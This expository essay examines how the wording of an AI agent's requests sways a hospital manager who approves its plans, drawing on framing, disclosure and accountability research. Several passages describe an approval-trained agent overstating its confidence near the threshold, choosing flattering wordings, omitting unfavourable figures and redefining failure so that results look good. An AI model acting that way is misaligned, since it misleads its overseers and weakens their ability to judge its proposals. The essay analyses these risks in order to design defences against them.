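The physicians received all of these cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. Half the recommendations were wrong, so a warning had far more chances to be useful than it would have with a reliable system. The most interesting feature for approvals is that the ratings averaged the judgments of three language models from different families, so no single model decided the rating.

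### Percentages, words, ranges and the chance of being wrong

The agent could write that a plan is "likely" to work, has a 90% chance of working, or has a 70% to 95% chance of working. It could also write that it is "90% sure" of its advice or "10% likely to be wrong".

The experiment with "not sure" and "sure" showed that readers respond sensibly to words, but "likely" could mean 65% or 95%. With the stakes above, the manager should refuse at 65% and approve at 95%. The hospital also can't check whether "likely" is calibrated unless the agent ties the word to a number.

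A percentage avoids both problems but doesn't show how well the agent knows the figure. A range of 70% to 95% does, and because it includes the break-even point of 80%, the manager can see that more evidence could change the decision. The agent would have to explain what the range means, for example that nine out of ten such ranges contain the true rate. Otherwise it could make the range so wide that it always contains the true rate.

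An AI can also convey doubt by listing alternatives. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment in which 101 radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases with help from a language model. The model's step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

Showing uncertainty can also reassure people. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on scans. When they could see where the AI was uncertain, they rated their trust in it at 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2 and took 39 seconds per scan instead of 45. Higher trust and faster review are improvements only if the physicians caught at least as many errors.

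None of these experiments compared "90% sure" with "10% likely to be wrong", and none tested ranges. Research on plans' success and failure rates suggests that the second wording would make managers more cautious. But because "wrong" describes the adviser rather than the plan, it might also lower trust in everything the agent proposes. A good test would assign the two wordings at random and measure separately how often managers accept bad advice and reject good advice. If "10% likely to be wrong" reduced acceptance of good and bad advice equally, it would reduce over-reliance only by increasing under-reliance.

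### What a proposer gains by overstating its confidence

The manager in the earlier example approves only plans with at least an 80% chance of working. If the agent reports its 65% plans as 85%, the manager approves all 100 and the hospital's gain of 37,500 hours disappears. An agent that learns from approvals has the most reason to exaggerate about plans just below the manager's threshold, because a small overstatement is enough to get them approved.

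There is also a case for overstating an AI's confidence. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI seemed more confident than it was. Exaggeration can help when people give good advice too little weight, but it also makes bad advice more persuasive, and it stops working once people learn to discount it.

How soon a manager could detect an agent's overconfidence depends on how often the agent is wrong. If it claims 90% confidence in each of 20 plans and only 15 work, the manager has good reason to suspect overconfidence, because a calibrated agent would do that badly only about 4% of the time. If it claims 97% when the true rate is 94%, 100 plans would produce six failures on average instead of three, but a calibrated agent would have six or more about 8% of the time. Overconfidence about rare failures can therefore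 go undetected for years.

Once the hospital has a long enough record, its software could show, beside each new claim, how often the agent's past plans with the same confidence figure succeeded. A manager who sees a claim of 90% might then learn that such plans succeeded 75% of the time. This works only while plans the agent rates higher succeed more often. If the agent claims 95% for every plan, the manager learns only its average success rate, and nothing specific to the current plan.

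## What approvers infer from a proposer's wording, and whether they discount it

When an agent overstates its confidence, it makes a false claim that a long enough record can expose. Writing "97% of such moves work" instead of "3% of such moves fail" involves no false claim, but it can still mislead a manager, depending on what the manager infers from it and whether that inference is sound.

### Whether it is irrational to respond to wording

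Researchers have often treated framing effects as proof that people choose irrationally. For the hospital's Saturday move, the argument runs as follows:

1. A choice should not change between equivalent descriptions.
2. "97% of such moves work" and "3% of such moves fail" are equivalent.
3. People approve the move more readily when they read that 97% work.
4. So these people are making a mistake.

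Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, object that the argument uses "equivalent" in two senses. The hospital's two descriptions are logically equivalent, since a reader can deduce each from the other, and premise 2 is true in that sense. They are information equivalent only if the reader can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which one the speaker chose. Premise 1 is reasonable only for information equivalence, because a person who ignores a useful clue will choose worse.

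Psychologists call such clues information leakage. Suppose the manager's colleagues describe 80% of their good plans by the success rate, but only 40% of their bad ones. If half of all plans are good, Bayes' rule gives a plan described by its success rate a better than even chance of being good:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{success wording}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 0.67$$

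The chance is 25% for a plan described by its failure rate. A manager who knows these habits should respond to the wording, even though anyone can convert a success rate into a failure rate.

In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie argue that the manager knows both that 97% work and that somebody wrote "97% work". The second fact doesn't follow from "3% fail". This answers a reply that a defender of the original argument could make, that the two statements must support the same conclusions because whatever follows from "97% work" also follows from "3% fail".

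According to this defence, readers learn the extra information from how people use words. In *Meaning and framing*, the philosopher Fisher asks what such effects imply about the meaning of the words themselves. If that meaning included some of the extra information, the two descriptions would not be fully equivalent, even before anyone considered the speaker.

### What speakers reveal by saying "half empty"

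Sher and McKenzie propose that speakers tend to mention whichever part of a whole is larger than they expected. To test this, they had people roll a die six times and describe the result. Some dice had five black sides and one white side, and others had the reverse. The researchers had secretly weighted each die towards one colour or the other. Among people who rolled black three times, 83% described the result by the number of black rolls if black was the rarer colour on their die, but only 36% did so if it was the more common one.

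Listeners pick up on the same habit. In another experiment, participants had a full glass of water and an empty one. The experimenter asked them to pour half the water into the empty glass and then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Either glass now fitted the request, but people chose the one that had started full more often when asked for a half-empty cup than when asked for a half-full one. Results were similar with cups a quarter or three quarters full. Questionnaires showed that participants had not realised the experiment was about how they interpreted the words.

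For a manager who doesn't know how often such moves usually fail, "3% fail" therefore suggests that 3% is high. Wording can also reveal what a speaker thinks of a plan. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a research team to a supervisor. Some had read about a brilliant team and others about an incompetent one with the same success rate. People were much more likely to describe the brilliant team by its successes than the incompetent one. In an earlier experiment by Duchon and colleagues, people gave less money to a team when they read how many of its projects had failed rather than how many had succeeded. They may have correctly taken the wording as a poor recommendation.

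The evidence is thinner for choices between a safe plan and a risky one. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full description of the disease problem, asked which programme they preferred, and then asked them to describe both programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it by the number of people saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. But most people, whichever programme they preferred, described the gamble by both of its outcomes. The standard experiment instead describes both programmes as gains or both as losses. Sher and McKenzie concluded that nobody yet knew how much information such wordings leak.

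### Whether these inferences cause the framing effect

Wording could also change ratings for reasons other than inference, such as the pleasant associations of a word like "works". To separate these explanations, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, asked 414 students in three groups to imagine recruiting for a college basketball team. One group read that a player "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots and rated his value from 0 to 10. A second group read the same descriptions but estimated how a typical player would perform. Each person in the third group received one of those estimates, along with both the percentage of shots the player made and the percentage he missed, and then rated him.

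| Task | Wording: "made 40%" | Wording: "missed 60%" |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the player after reading the wording | 4.93 | 3.42 |
| Estimate a typical player's share of shots made | 42% | 49% |
| Rate the player after reading someone else's estimate | 5.50 | 4.46 |

The last row shows the wording that the person who made the estimate had read. The raters all read the same description of the player, yet their ratings still differed in the usual direction. Inferences about what is typical are therefore enough to produce a framing effect.

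They may not account for all of it. The effect size was 0.40 in the third group and 0.81 in the first, although the difference could be due to chance. Reading an estimate on the screen may also influence people more than an inference they have only partly made. And the scenario described the player's record as "quite unusual", which may have exaggerated every difference in the table.

If people use wording to fill gaps in their knowledge, those who know the subject should respond to it less. In a second experiment, Leong and colleagues gave 364 people a quiz on professional basketball and asked them to rate a player's free throws and a medical treatment. Positive wording raised the player's rating by an estimated 2.27 points among people who got every quiz question wrong and by 0.56 among those who got all six right. Basketball knowledge made almost no difference to the effect on the medical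 treatment, which was 2.46 points for the least knowledgeable and 2.38 for the most. In an unplanned analysis, this pattern appeared only among women, and men showed no framing effect in the basketball question at any level of knowledge.

This seems to conflict with the lung-cancer study, in which the choice between survival and mortality wording affected physicians as much as patients. Leong and colleagues reply that the study's brief scenarios gave physicians little chance to use what they knew, and that experts may lack the figure they need. The hospital's manager would benefit from knowing how often similar moves fail. A manager who knows that a 1% failure rate is normal can see that 3% is high under either wording.

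### When readers know that the wording means nothing

One defence of framing effects is that responding to wording is good reasoning, because speakers choose their wording for a reason. If people respond only for that reason, they should ignore the wording once they know that the speaker had no choice or wants to mislead them. Critics of this defence reply that people still respond. Most framing experiments can't settle this, because researchers assign the wording at random but don't tell participants.

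Some evidence favours the critics. The framing effect persisted among Mayiwar's Norwegian professionals even though they read both the gain and loss versions, and a speaker who presents both reveals no preference for either. In six other experiments with 1,211 people, reducing a speaker's apparent freedom to choose the wording only occasionally weakened the framing effect. If inference fully explained the effect, this change should have removed it each time.

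Making the speaker a competitor weakened the effect more consistently in those experiments. Leong and McKenzie (2018), in *Friend or Foe?*, found a similar result with 73 pairs of students. One student in each pair chose between two equivalent descriptions, and the other tried to guess the reference point behind the choice. In the first 16 rounds, both scored a point when the guess was right. In the next 16, the student who chose the description scored only when the guess was wrong. Descriptions reflected the reference point in the cooperative rounds, and guessers used them to infer it, but neither pattern was statistically detectable in the competitive rounds.

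So people can stop relying on wording when they know the speaker wants them to be wrong. But these students knew the scoring rule, received feedback, and always played the cooperative rounds first. An approver's position is also less clear. An agent that gains from every approval shares the manager's interest when its plan is good and has the opposite interest when its plan is bad, and the manager doesn't know whether the plan is good.

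To resist a message, readers may need a specific reason to do so as well as the ability to notice what it implies. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied sentences such as "girls do just as well as boys at math", which asserts equality but makes boys the standard. Across experiments with 1,593 people, those better at reading implied meanings showed stronger framing effects. In the first experiment, participants also said which part of the text had influenced them most. The table shows the share who then judged boys to be naturally better at mathematics.

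| Whether readers said these sentences influenced them | "Girls do as well as boys" | "Boys do as well as girls" |
|---|---|---|
| No | 77% | 35% |
| Yes | 51% | 29% |

The effect was weaker among people who recognised the sentences' influence. When the sentences compared children from Montana and Wyoming, a comparison with no stereotype to resist, recognising the influence made no clear difference. Holmes and colleagues infer that some people understood the implied message and rejected it, though they acknowledge that their evidence is indirect.

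The hospital's agent could write that "the new system is as reliable as the old one" or that "the old system is as reliable as the new one". Only the second wording makes the new system the standard for comparison. A manager who is good at inferring what wording implies would be more likely to absorb that suggestion, and would have little reason to object unless they already doubted the agent.

Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychology of Framing*, conclude from a wide review that framing effects are a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. Even if that is true with most speakers, a speaker who has learned how people respond could still exploit them. Sher and McKenzie found that people can anticipate such responses. When told to persuade someone to choose the sure programme in the disease problem, participants more often described both programmes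 in terms of lives saved.

### What to infer when a proposer leaves something out

Economists have a standard argument that proposers with a stake in the decision should end up disclosing everything. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981. Suppose a plan's failure rate is equally likely to be 1%, 3%, 5% or 7%. The agent knows the rate and can report it or omit it, but can't lie.

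- A manager who assumes that silent plans are average expects a failure rate of 4%. Agents with rates of 1% and 3% then gain by reporting them.
- Once they do, only plans with rates of 5% and 7% remain silent, and these average 6%. An agent with a 5% rate now gains by reporting it too.
- Only the 7% plans are left, so the manager should read silence as 7%.

The argument depends on the manager being sceptical of silence. If the manager keeps assuming that silent agents have an average failure rate, agents with 5% and 7% failure rates will keep quiet and benefit. The argument also assumes that the agent has the figure, that the manager knows this, that reporting takes no money or effort, and that the manager can verify the report. An agent that has never tested its plan may omit the failure rate because it doesn't know it. The manager can't infer a 7% failure rate from that silence, although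 an untested plan gives them other reasons to worry.

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the prediction in a laboratory experiment published in 2021. One player saw a secret number and could either show it to a second player or say nothing. The first player earned more when the second guessed high, and the second earned more for an accurate guess. First players usually showed high numbers and withheld low ones. The guessers should have treated silence as a sign of a very low number, but on average they guessed too high. Their stated beliefs showed the same mistake, so they had misjudged what silence meant. The players who withheld low numbers had predicted this mistake fairly well.

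Repeated feedback made the guessers more sceptical. Approvers rarely get such feedback. If plans have an undisclosed 7% failure rate, for example, a manager might approve many of them before a failure reveals what the agent left out.

Assuming the worst about what a proposer leaves out protects approvers more against incomplete disclosure than against equivalent wording. A request that gives a 97% success rate also discloses the 3% failure rate, so the manager has no missing figure to assume the worst about. The manager can still ask why the agent gave the success rate rather than the failure rate, but answering that requires some idea of how the agent chooses its wording.

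### Recognising persuasion, and trusting a speaker without following them

In 1994, the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright gave the name "persuasion knowledge" to people's beliefs about how and why others try to influence them. They argued that people develop this knowledge throughout their lives and use it to manage their responses to persuasion. Recognising something as a tactic changes its meaning. For example, a shop assistant's compliment may stop seeming friendly once the customer realises it is part of a sales technique.

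A success rate in a request for approval is harder to recognise as a tactic, because honest proposers use success rates too. Persuasion knowledge can also affect people's opinion of a speaker without changing their decision. Gideon Keren showed this in 2007 with two butchers who described the same meat, one by the percentage that was fat and the other by the percentage that was fat-free. People tended to trust the butcher who mentioned fat, but preferred to buy from the one who described the meat as fat-free.

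Asking managers whether they trust an agent is therefore a poor way to learn whether its wording influences them. It also matters which response from managers a developer rewards in training. An agent rewarded for honesty ratings might learn to describe a plan by its failure rate, while one rewarded for approvals might learn to describe the same plan by its success rate.

Negative wording can also make a statement seem more accurate. Thomas Koch and Christina Peter reported in 2017 that people judged political messages more likely to be true when they were worded negatively instead of positively. One plausible reason is that people expect politicians to present things favourably, so an unfavourable description seems candid. But equivalent negative and positive descriptions of a plan's risk are equally accurate. An agent could even gain credibility by writing "3% fail" and then use it to support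 an estimate the manager can't check.

Experiments on political framing offer some evidence of how much influence interested speakers have overall. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) pooled 138 of them and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, negligible effects on behaviour, and small effects when people read competing frames. A manager who hears only from the agent has no competing frame to weaken the effect. Approving a plan also takes only one click, so it may be closer to expressing an attitude than to the behaviour that political campaigns try to change.

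### Telling the approver about a conflict of interest

If people fail to discount biased advice because they don't know about the bias, disclosing it should help. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in 2005. Participants guessed how much money was in jars of coins, with advice from people who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, and the researchers told some of the participants they advised about this incentive.

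Advisers who benefited from high guesses exaggerated more when that interest was disclosed to the people guessing. The guessers discounted the advice, but too little to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and his co-authors suggested that advisers may have exaggerated to counter the discount they expected, or may have felt that a warning gave them permission to be biased.

The same researchers found further support for these explanations in 2011, but the result doesn't hold in every setting. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found in 2013 that disclosing an adviser's interests neither helped nor harmed. In 2014, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found that disclosure helped when advisers could choose whether to have a conflict of interest, because advisers who would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid having one.

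Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that when advisers disclosed a conflict of interest, people trusted the advice less but could feel more pressure to follow it, since refusing might look like an accusation of dishonesty. The pressure was weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser or when people could decide in private. A manager probably worries less about insulting an AI agent, but could feel the same pressure if the colleague who built the agent is waiting for an answer.

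If every request carried the notice "this agent was trained to win approval", the notice could backfire even if the agent didn't take it as permission to exaggerate. Managers might respond by subtracting a few points from every success rate, and if training continues to reward approvals, the agent may learn to add those points back. The agent has less room to exaggerate figures that the hospital can verify, but it can still switch from one true wording to another.

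### Explanations written by AI systems

Direct evidence suggests that people may not be suspicious enough of plain AI explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues asked 320 people to predict either whether an adult earned above a certain income or whether a student would pass a class. Everyone saw predictions by GPT-4o, which was right roughly two thirds to three quarters of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also read a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

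Only the neutral explanations produced a statistically significant increase in how much people followed the AI, compared with showing the prediction alone. The increase with mildly persuasive explanations was borderline, and reliance appeared to taper off when the explanations were extremely persuasive. The researchers had expected reliance to rise with persuasiveness. Accuracy was about the same in all four groups.

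An unplanned analysis suggests why greater reliance didn't improve accuracy. People who saw only predictions followed correct ones more often than wrong ones. Explanations appeared to increase reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, so people became less selective. This needs confirmation in a study designed to test it, but it is similar to the result for Cabitza's nurses, who deferred more to wrong advice with some explanations.

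Marusich and colleagues suggest that readers may have found the extremely persuasive explanations unconvincing. These explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language, which makes a sales attempt easy to recognise, and people took longer to answer after reading them. If readers were unconvinced, persuasion knowledge protected them from obvious pressure but not from explanations that sounded impartial. All the explanations were sincere arguments for whatever the model had predicted, but Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

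AI systems can also persuade people over a whole conversation. In a June 2026 preprint, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The donation result shows that AI persuasion can affect what people do as well as what they say. Neither result isolates the effect of framing, because the AI systems may have won by finding better facts and arguments. A better argument may give an approver good reason to say yes, but describing the same plan as "97% work" rather than "3% fail" does not.

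### What motive to ascribe to an agent trained to win approval

People usually judge a persuader by asking what the persuader wants. A salesperson wants a commission, and a colleague may want the hospital's bookings to run smoothly. It is unclear whether an AI agent wants anything in the ordinary sense, but a manager can ask instead what its training rewarded.

If training rewarded approvals, it strengthened whatever wording came before a yes, whether the plan was good or bad. This can happen without any intention to mislead. The colleagues in the earlier calculation used success wording twice as often for good plans as for bad ones. Suppose the agent has learned to use it for 95% of both. Then

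$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{success wording}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.95} = 0.5$$

The agent's wording gives the manager no information. A manager who reads the agent's requests as if a colleague had written them will still put the chance at 67%. The manager's way of reasoning is sound, but it relies on a pattern that training has removed. If managers had rewarded candid descriptions instead, the agent's use of failure rates would be equally uninformative.

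The manager should not treat every AI agent this way. An agent rewarded for how its plans turn out would have less reason to make bad plans look good. Language models also learn from text in which people's wording reflects what they expected, so a model's wording may carry some of the same clues unless later training removes them. An agent's developer can say what its training rewarded, but approvers seldom see that information.

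Without evidence to the contrary, it is safer to assume that the agent words its requests to win approval, as a salesperson would. This is a reason to ignore which of several equivalent descriptions the agent chose, but not to reject the plan or assume that a verified figure is false. A manager who lowered every 97% chance of success to 75% out of suspicion would refuse the Saturday move even when the only alternative was doing nothing, because its expected saving of 850 hours would look like an expected loss of 250.

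The hospital can also test whether an agent's wording is informative. It would take past plans with the same stated chance of success and check whether those described by their success rates worked more often than those described by their failure rates. If they did, the manager would have a reason to consider the wording. The test would need many plans, with enough of them described each way.

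## Requiring reasons from approvers, and other protections against framing

An agent's wording may influence even a manager who has resolved to ignore it. To reduce this influence, the hospital can require more of the manager, such as written reasons for each decision, or change the request the manager reads.

### Answering for a decision, explaining it and bearing its costs

An organisation can make three different demands on an approver:

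- **Accountability** means expecting to answer to someone. The manager knows that the hospital's director will ask about the Saturday move.
- **Justification** means having to give reasons. The approval form has a box for them, whether or not anyone reads it.
- **Responsibility** here means bearing the consequences. If the move fails, the 4,000 lost hours come out of the manager's own budget.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, increases it or makes no difference. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability helps most when people learn about it before forming an opinion, don't know their audience's views, and expect to be asked how they decided rather than how things turned out.

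In *Accountability*, Tetlock assumes that people generally want the approval and respect of those they answer to. If the manager knows that the director wants the new booking system, the easiest way to satisfy the director is to approve it. A manager who doesn't know the director's view has to prepare for objections from either side.

Advance notice of the review matters because a manager who first hears of it after approving the move already has a decision to defend. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock said that this is when "you really hunker down and raise the defenses".

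Questions about the process are also fairer, since 3% of sound approvals like this one will still end in failure. If the director judges a manager only by results, the manager has a reason to refuse good plans. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that favour judging the process, but also notes gaps in that research. A manager judged on process may learn to complete the required steps without thinking about the plan. Most accountability experiments lasted a single session, so they can't show whether managers would still think carefully after a year of weekly requests.

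### Whether giving reasons reduces the framing effect

Researchers expected that people who had to give reasons would think harder and notice other ways of describing a problem. Miller and Fagley (1991), Takemura (1993 and 1994) and Sieck and Yates (1997) tested this with mixed results. LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, reviewed these experiments and ran a larger one.

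| Experiment | Result when people gave reasons |
|---|---|
| Miller and Fagley, 1991 | The effect disappeared in two problems but appeared in another |
| Takemura, 1993 | 54% took the gamble under gain wording and 81% under loss wording |
| Takemura, 1994 | No framing effect |
| Sieck and Yates, 1997 | A smaller effect, with a gap of 18 points in the disease problem |
| LeBoeuf and Shafir, 2003 | Framing effects in all seven problems |

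Takemura did not count the 1993 result as a framing effect, because most people took the gamble under both wordings. LeBoeuf and Shafir disagree, arguing that a framing effect depends on how far the wording shifts people's choices, here by 27 points, not on whether the majority changes sides.

LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 365 Princeton students one version of each problem and asked half of them to explain their choices. In the disease problem, 28% of students chose the gamble under gain wording and 68% under loss wording. Asking for reasons clearly changed the framing effect in only one problem, the choice between surgery and radiation, where it made the effect stronger. With 28 statistical tests, one such result could easily be due to chance. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking followed the wording about as often as the others (a correlation of 0.02).

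The studies' designs explain some of the disagreement. Miller and Fagley found no framing effect in several of their problems even when nobody had to give reasons, so requiring reasons had little framing effect to remove. Sieck and Yates made people consider a problem for 50 minutes before choosing, which may have weakened their memory of the original wording.

Longer thought may matter more than written reasons, but the evidence on that conflicts too. In Takemura's *Effect of Decision Time on Framing of Decision*, people who thought for a relatively short time showed the usual framing effect, while those who thought for longer did not. Yet *On undesirable consequences of thinking* (2007) reports three studies, one of which varied accountability, where framing effects were strongest when people could think hard about the problem. Extra effort did not strengthen the effect when the context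 left people less to work out for themselves. This suggests that a manager who thinks hard about an incomplete request may fill its gaps with whatever the wording implies.

### Consistent answers and answers free of framing

The experiments also differ in whether people saw one description or both. In a second experiment, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 students both versions of the disease problem, about 50 minutes apart. Among those who most enjoyed effortful thinking, 79% made the same choice both times, compared with 65% of the rest. But the wording influenced the first choices of both groups equally, so the more thoughtful students were better at repeating an answer that the wording had already affected.

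Vieider (2008), in *Separating Real Incentives and Accountability*, asked 166 people in Rotterdam to choose between a sure amount and a gamble, with a gain version and a loss version on the same page. In the gain version, they received €20 and could add €5 for certain or take a 25% chance of adding €20. In the loss version, they received €40 and could give up €15 for certain or take a 75% chance of losing €20. The final amounts were the same in both versions. Some participants answered anonymously, while others expected to explain their choices in an interview. Vieider also varied whether participants might receive real money. The table gives the share who chose differently in the two versions.

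| | Anonymous | Expected an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Imaginary money | 56% | 40% |
| Real money | 52% | 37% |

Having to explain their choices therefore made people more consistent. Real money did not, though it did make them less willing to gamble when the options were worded as losses. Participants who had to explain their choices took almost seven minutes longer to complete the questionnaire.

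Accountability made people more consistent but did not always reduce the influence of wording. With imaginary money, gain wording made the sure amount more popular by 28 points in the anonymous group and 26 points in the accountable group. The gap barely changed because accountability reduced switches in both the expected and unexpected directions. With real money, the gap was 19 points in the anonymous group and −5 in the accountable group, but each group had only about 40 people.

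At the hospital, asking the manager to give reasons will probably do little to reduce the effect of framing if the manager reads only one description. It may help more when the request contains both descriptions, because the manager can then see that the decision should be the same for each.

### Choosing what is easiest to defend

When no answer is clearly correct, accountable people tend to choose the one they can most easily justify. Vieider cites research in which accountability made people more averse to unknown probabilities and more likely to pick a compromise between extremes. A manager who expects to be questioned about the decision may be especially likely to choose an agent's preferred plan if the agent lists it between a very cheap plan and a very expensive one.

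The audience also affects what is easy to defend. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which accountability sometimes led advertising professionals to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. Hall (2015) lists further harms that researchers have linked to accountability, including age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

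Another difficulty is that an agent's request supplies reasons the manager can copy. "97% of such moves work, and this one saves 1,000 hours" would look like a good justification on the approval form, but it repeats the agent's frame. The hospital could instead ask for one reason against the plan, in the manager's own words. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) did not test framing, but they found that listing reasons against an answer made people's confidence in it more accurate, while listing reasons in favour did not.

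The form should ask for reasons for refusals as well as approvals. If only approvals require an explanation, refusing is quicker and approvers don't have to defend it.

### Accountability for decisions made with automated advice

Accountability could also make people check automated advice more carefully. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but says there is surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automated systems.

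The result was weaker for professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had them fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. In an unplanned analysis, pilots who already felt accountable did better, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. A rule that makes the hospital's manager answer for each approval may not produce the same sense of accountability.

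Adding a second approver may not help much either, since both approvers read the same request with the same framing. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews made as many automation errors as people working alone. Training reduced the errors people made by following wrong instructions, but not those they made by missing problems the automation failed to report. Milch (2008) found that groups showed about the same framing effect as individuals in a risky choice.

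Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), tested how the division of responsibility affects physicians who use AI. They randomly assigned 105 physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning and could revise any answer that differed from it. A lower figure in the last column means confidence was closer to accuracy.

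| Responsibility for the diagnosis | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Physician and AI developer equally responsible | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminders when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made no clear difference. Equal responsibility made confidence much less accurate and may also have lowered accuracy, though that difference could be due to chance. Reminders at the moment of disagreement improved both.

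It is unclear why the reminders worked. Physicians in the last two groups accepted and acted on the AI's advice more often than those in the first two, but one of those last two groups did worse than the control group and the other did better, so greater willingness to follow the AI can't explain both results. Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less vigilant, but they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. Each group had only 24 physicians, and Liu and Wu warn that people may start to ignore such reminders over time.

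The physicians also had a first answer of their own, which an approver usually lacks. To copy this, the hospital could ask the manager to estimate the move's chance of success from its records before opening the agent's request. A reminder would appear if the two estimates differed widely. This would draw attention to doubtful figures, but it would not correct the effect of wording when the manager and the agent agree on the figures.

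### Showing or writing the opposite description

The remaining protections change the request or what the manager does with it. The times in this table are rough estimates for the hospital.

| Protection | Effects it addresses | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Both descriptions | Gain or loss wording, success or failure rates | Seconds of extra reading |
| Restatement by the approver | The same effects, if the approver converts the figures correctly | A minute or two for each plan |
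| Fixed template | Baselines, relative risks, unequal denominators, vague worst cases | Design work once, then a few minutes for each plan |
| Independent description | Selective emphasis and omissions as well as wording | Up to several hours of someone else's work |

The evidence for all four protections comes from studies of other tasks, such as medical choices, bets and advice from language models, so it does not directly show how well they would work for a person who approves an AI system's plans.

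Showing both descriptions takes the least effort of the four protections. According to LeBoeuf and Shafir, Barbara McNeil and colleagues had some success with it in 1988, and doctors and patients in the drug trial described earlier judged most accurately when they saw all the formats together. But people may not combine the two descriptions into a single view. Lawson (2021) reports that people who saw gain and loss versions on one page stayed anchored to whichever they read first. The hospital's software should therefore choose the order at random. The first description could still sway a particular decision, but the agent could no longer choose which way it does so.

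Writing the opposite description takes the manager more effort than reading it. Given "a 97% chance of saving 1,000 hours", the manager would write "3 in 100 such moves fail, and each failure loses 4,000 hours". The manager should do this before answering, because the thoughtful students in LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiment stuck to an answer that the first wording had influenced. There is also reason to doubt this method, because telling language models to consider both probabilities helped less than rewriting the probability for them.

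A restatement can show the manager that an answer depends on wording, but not which answer is right. The break-even point can help the manager judge that. The Saturday move is better on average than doing nothing if its chance of success is above 80%, however it is described. A manager who still hesitates at 97% may legitimately dislike large losses or may doubt the figure. Neither the restatement nor the break-even point would reveal the vendor's update if the agent had left it out.

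### Templates and independent descriptions

A fixed template can prevent some of these omissions. For the hospital, it would require a comparison of the move's expected results with the current situation and with the results of refusing. It would also require the risks per 1,000 cases with and without the move, and the worst case, its probability and whether staff could reverse it. The agent would supply the figures, and separate software would calculate both success and failure rates and display them in a standard layout, perhaps with an icon array for each risk. If the agent left a field empty, the software would display "not given", because people tend to be too trusting when a proposer leaves information out.

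Clear wording may not remove every framing effect. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2015) report in *Framing Effects are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* that the effect in choices like the disease problem survives when researchers make the meaning of the options explicit. Explaining how the gains and losses are connected might help more. In 1996, Jou and colleagues eliminated the effect by adding a reason why saving some people or property meant losing the rest. The hospital's template could include a line explaining why one move can produce either the saving or the loss.

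The agent would still control the figures and the definition of failure. If it counted a move as successful whenever the new system started, even if staff spent the next week correcting bookings, the template would show a misleading 97%. Approvers also become less vigilant over many prompts, so the hospital should save a long form for whole plans and for actions that staff can't easily reverse, rather than use it for every small command.

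An independent description can also address how failure is defined, if its author sees more than the agent's request. Someone who only summarised the request would repeat its omissions. The hospital's IT department could check the records of earlier moves, ask the vendor about the update and decide what counts as a failure. A second language model could write a description faster, but it should work from the underlying records and figures rather than the agent's prose, because gain and loss wording can influence models too.

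The IT department would also frame its own description, and it might stress the risks if it expected blame for a failed move. The manager could read the department's description first and then look for differences in the agent's version. If the IT department counts 8 failures in 100 past moves and the agent counts 3, the manager should find out what happened in the other 5 before deciding.
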